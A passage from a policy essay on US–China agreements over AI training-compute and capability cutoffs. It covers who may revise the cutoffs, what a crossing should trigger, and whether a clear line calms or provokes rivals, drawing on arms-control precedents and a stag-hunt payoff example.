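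The margin should also allow for progress to speed up, since many of these agreements are meant to catch that danger. If the doubling time fell by half, the 43-hour cutoff would have to drop to about 6 hours, a level Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026. Faster tests would help here too, since on the monthly schedule the cutoff would fall only from 145 hours to about 66. Negotiators could also require an extra test whenever a developer finishes a large training run or starts using a new model for its own research. The cutoff also needs a margin for measurement error, but setting every margin at its most cautious value would leave no useful cutoff.

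AI Futures Project recommends slowing down aggressively at about the point it calls "Automated Coder", when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its staff's median estimates for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. It warns that models may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that this one has arrived, which is another reason to set the line early. A numerical cutoff well below the milestone would be less meaningful but would give officials less to debate.

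### Who may change the cutoff

Better algorithms steadily weaken a compute limit, and capability tests become outdated as developers make progress, so the parties need a way to revise both. Each revision rule favors one party or another.

| Revision rule | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The cutoff changes by an agreed factor each year | The factor may be wrong |
| Technical body | Experts from both sides choose the new number | The experts answer to their governments and may deadlock |
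| Expiry date | The cutoff lapses unless both sides renew it | Either side can prepare for the day it lapses |
| Unanimous consent | The cutoff stays until every party agrees to change it | A party that gains from an outdated cutoff can block any change |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the 10²⁵ cutoff to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The Commission has this power because the member states share a legal order that grants it, while the United States and China have no comparable legal order above them.

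Scher and colleagues also allow the parties to change the cutoffs after the agreement takes effect. A council that begins with only the United States and China would govern the agreement, and amendments would need the support of only a few parties so that it can adapt. Two countries can decide faster than a hundred, but if the council decides by consensus, each of the two has a veto, and every powerful country that joins later may want one as well.

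The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds the United States, China and Russia, has a procedure closer to the EU's. Some technical changes take effect if its executive council recommends them and no member objects within 90 days. But after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, its members took 20 months to add the Novichok agents to the convention's lists, and the change took effect seven months later. A task horizon that doubles every 105 days would have doubled almost eight times in those 27 months.

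Expiry dates at least force governments to revisit the terms. The SALT I limit on missile launchers ran for five years, and when it lapsed in October 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union announced they would keep observing it while they negotiated. Two AI rivals could do the same. But expiry would also give each side its first legal chance to use any overhang. Expiry dates are therefore safer for individual tests, which the parties have to replace anyway, than for a whole agreement.

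These rules can work together. The parties might start with a reporting cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP that is divided by three each year by default. A technical body could change that factor to anything between two and six, and only the two governments could go outside that range. After two years, the cutoff would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by default, or between 2.8 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ if the technical body chose a different factor. If the body deadlocked, the default would apply, so a government would gain less by telling its experts to block every change.

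A ban should be harder to change suddenly than a reporting requirement. If experts could tighten a ban on their own, they could stop a training run for which a company had already bought the chips. Governments would probably accept automatic changes to the reporting cutoff but insist on approving any change to a ban.

### What a crossing should trigger

The response to a crossing could range from a message to a halt. A false alarm does more harm when the response is more severe, so the parties should require stronger evidence for more severe responses.

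| Response | What the state that crosses must do | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the other side within an agreed time | Paperwork and some lost secrecy | Either measure is above its cutoff |
| Consultation | Explain the result and its plans | Delay and further disclosure | Either measure, with a result the other side cannot explain |
| Inspection | Admit inspectors or joint testers | Exposure of valuable secrets | Both measures, or a refusal to consult |
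| Pause | Stop further training and stop using the model for research | Lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead | Both measures, confirmed by a joint test |

Washington and Beijing have already agreed on a channel that could carry notices of a crossing. Sedensky describes the proposal behind it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. Incidents are reported after something has gone wrong, but a developer can usually foresee a crossing months ahead. Officials should therefore label the two kinds of message differently, so that neither government mistakes a planned training run for an emergency.

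A severe response also discourages honesty. A government that cares only about its own costs will report a crossing if:

cost of reporting < chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a government that hides a model has a 30% chance of being exposed and would lose 100 units if it were. Its expected loss from hiding is 30 units, so it will report the model if it would lose less than that by reporting. If it would lose 5 units by giving notice and 60 by pausing for a long time, it will report when the rule requires only a notice and hide the model when the rule requires a pause. A pause therefore needs much better verification than a notice, and inspectors could not yet provide that.

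The agreement would also have to decide who pauses. If only the country that crosses the cutoff has to stop, its rival gains on it every week. If both have to stop, the leader's progress halts the follower too, although the follower may be glad to keep the leader from going further. A follower could even favour a low cutoff because it expects its rival to cross first. Short pauses with a fixed end would make the choice of who pauses less important. If China needs a year to catch up with a halted United States, a one-month pause would erase roughly a twelfth of the American lead, while an open-ended one could erase all of it.

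AI Futures Project describes a possible domestic pause in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. They could still stockpile data for later, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The group thinks such a rule might be hard to set up quickly and securely between states. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. The group wants governments to prepare by developing equipment that would let chips run existing models but not train new ones.

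The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports preparing the means to slow AI down. He also warns that international restraint tends to concentrate control over AI in a few hands and can strengthen the relative position of authoritarian governments. For these reasons he thinks a particular pause could be a mistake even while serious risk from AI remains. An automatic pause would leave no room for that judgement. Leaving the decision to consultation would be slower, but both governments would find such an agreement easier to sign.

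Scher and colleagues propose stronger enforcement than any response in the table. Their measures begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and extend to disrupting a project that is heading for superintelligence. If governments that do not share the researchers' fear of extinction agreed to a clause allowing such disruption, each side would have a legal argument for sabotage whenever it thought the other was cheating.

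### Whether a clear line calms rivals or provokes them

A clear line can reassure each side that the other is not rushing ahead. Carlsmith argues that an AI race may be less hopeless than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

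To compare the choices, we can assign invented values of 100 to a world led by your country, 70 to a shared one, 40 to one led by the rival, and 0 to extinction. We also assume that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) ÷ 2 = 33 |

You do better to match your rival's pace, whether it goes slowly or rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. With these values, going slowly is the better choice if you are at least 57% sure that the rival is doing the same. A cutoff with decent verification might give you that much confidence, even if inspectors could never be certain.

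The result changes if a government does not believe in the shared danger. If it puts the risk of extinction at 5% in every case, rushing alone is worth 95 and mutual restraint only 66.5, so it will rush whatever the rival does. Carlsmith makes the same point about players who dismiss the risk. A clear line would not restrain such a government unless crossing it brought a penalty. It is hard to tell from public statements which game Washington and Beijing think they are playing.

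Once a line is set, both sides also know how much they can do without crossing it. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran must not be allowed to accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms enriched to 20%. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of the uranium into material for reactor fuel. But it shifted its effort to installing thousands more centrifuges, which would have let it build a bomb faster if it later chose to.

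AI developers would have less reason to work just below a cutoff if their duties increased gradually. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might require a one-page notice and a run of 10²⁵ a longer one, with inspection only at 10²⁶. A developer would gain little by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴. Rhodium Group describes AI's growing role in AI research as a spectrum, not a single threshold, which also supports using several cutoffs.

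A final dash is more dangerous than work just below the line. A state might make one before a limit takes effect, as the United States did with its large nuclear tests before 1976. It might also break out later and use the overhang. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips. Carlsmith also mentions that countries could cooperate to build data centres that would be easy to attack if cooperation broke down. This vulnerability might deter a dash, but it would also make a surprise attack easier for a state that had hidden some of its own chips.

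The most serious objection is that a public cutoff could add to the pressure to attack in states that already see a case for preventive sabotage. Without a line, a cautious leader can tell the generals that the evidence is unclear. Once the leader has publicly called a number intolerable, doing nothing after a rival passes it looks like weakness. But a crossing does not automatically lead to an attack. Iran passed the equivalent of Netanyahu's line years before Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

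Netanyahu's line was a threat by one government, whereas a reporting cutoff would be agreed between states. It would sit well below the feared level, and a state that crossed it would only have to notify the other side. Such a cutoff is more likely to calm rivals than to provoke them, because without it they would be acting on rumours about an undefined AGI threshold. A line that triggers a pause or an attack is more likely to encourage secrecy and a rush towards AGI. To keep the reporting cutoff distinct from that kind of line, the agreement should state that crossing the cutoff is lawful and that only failing to report it is a breach.
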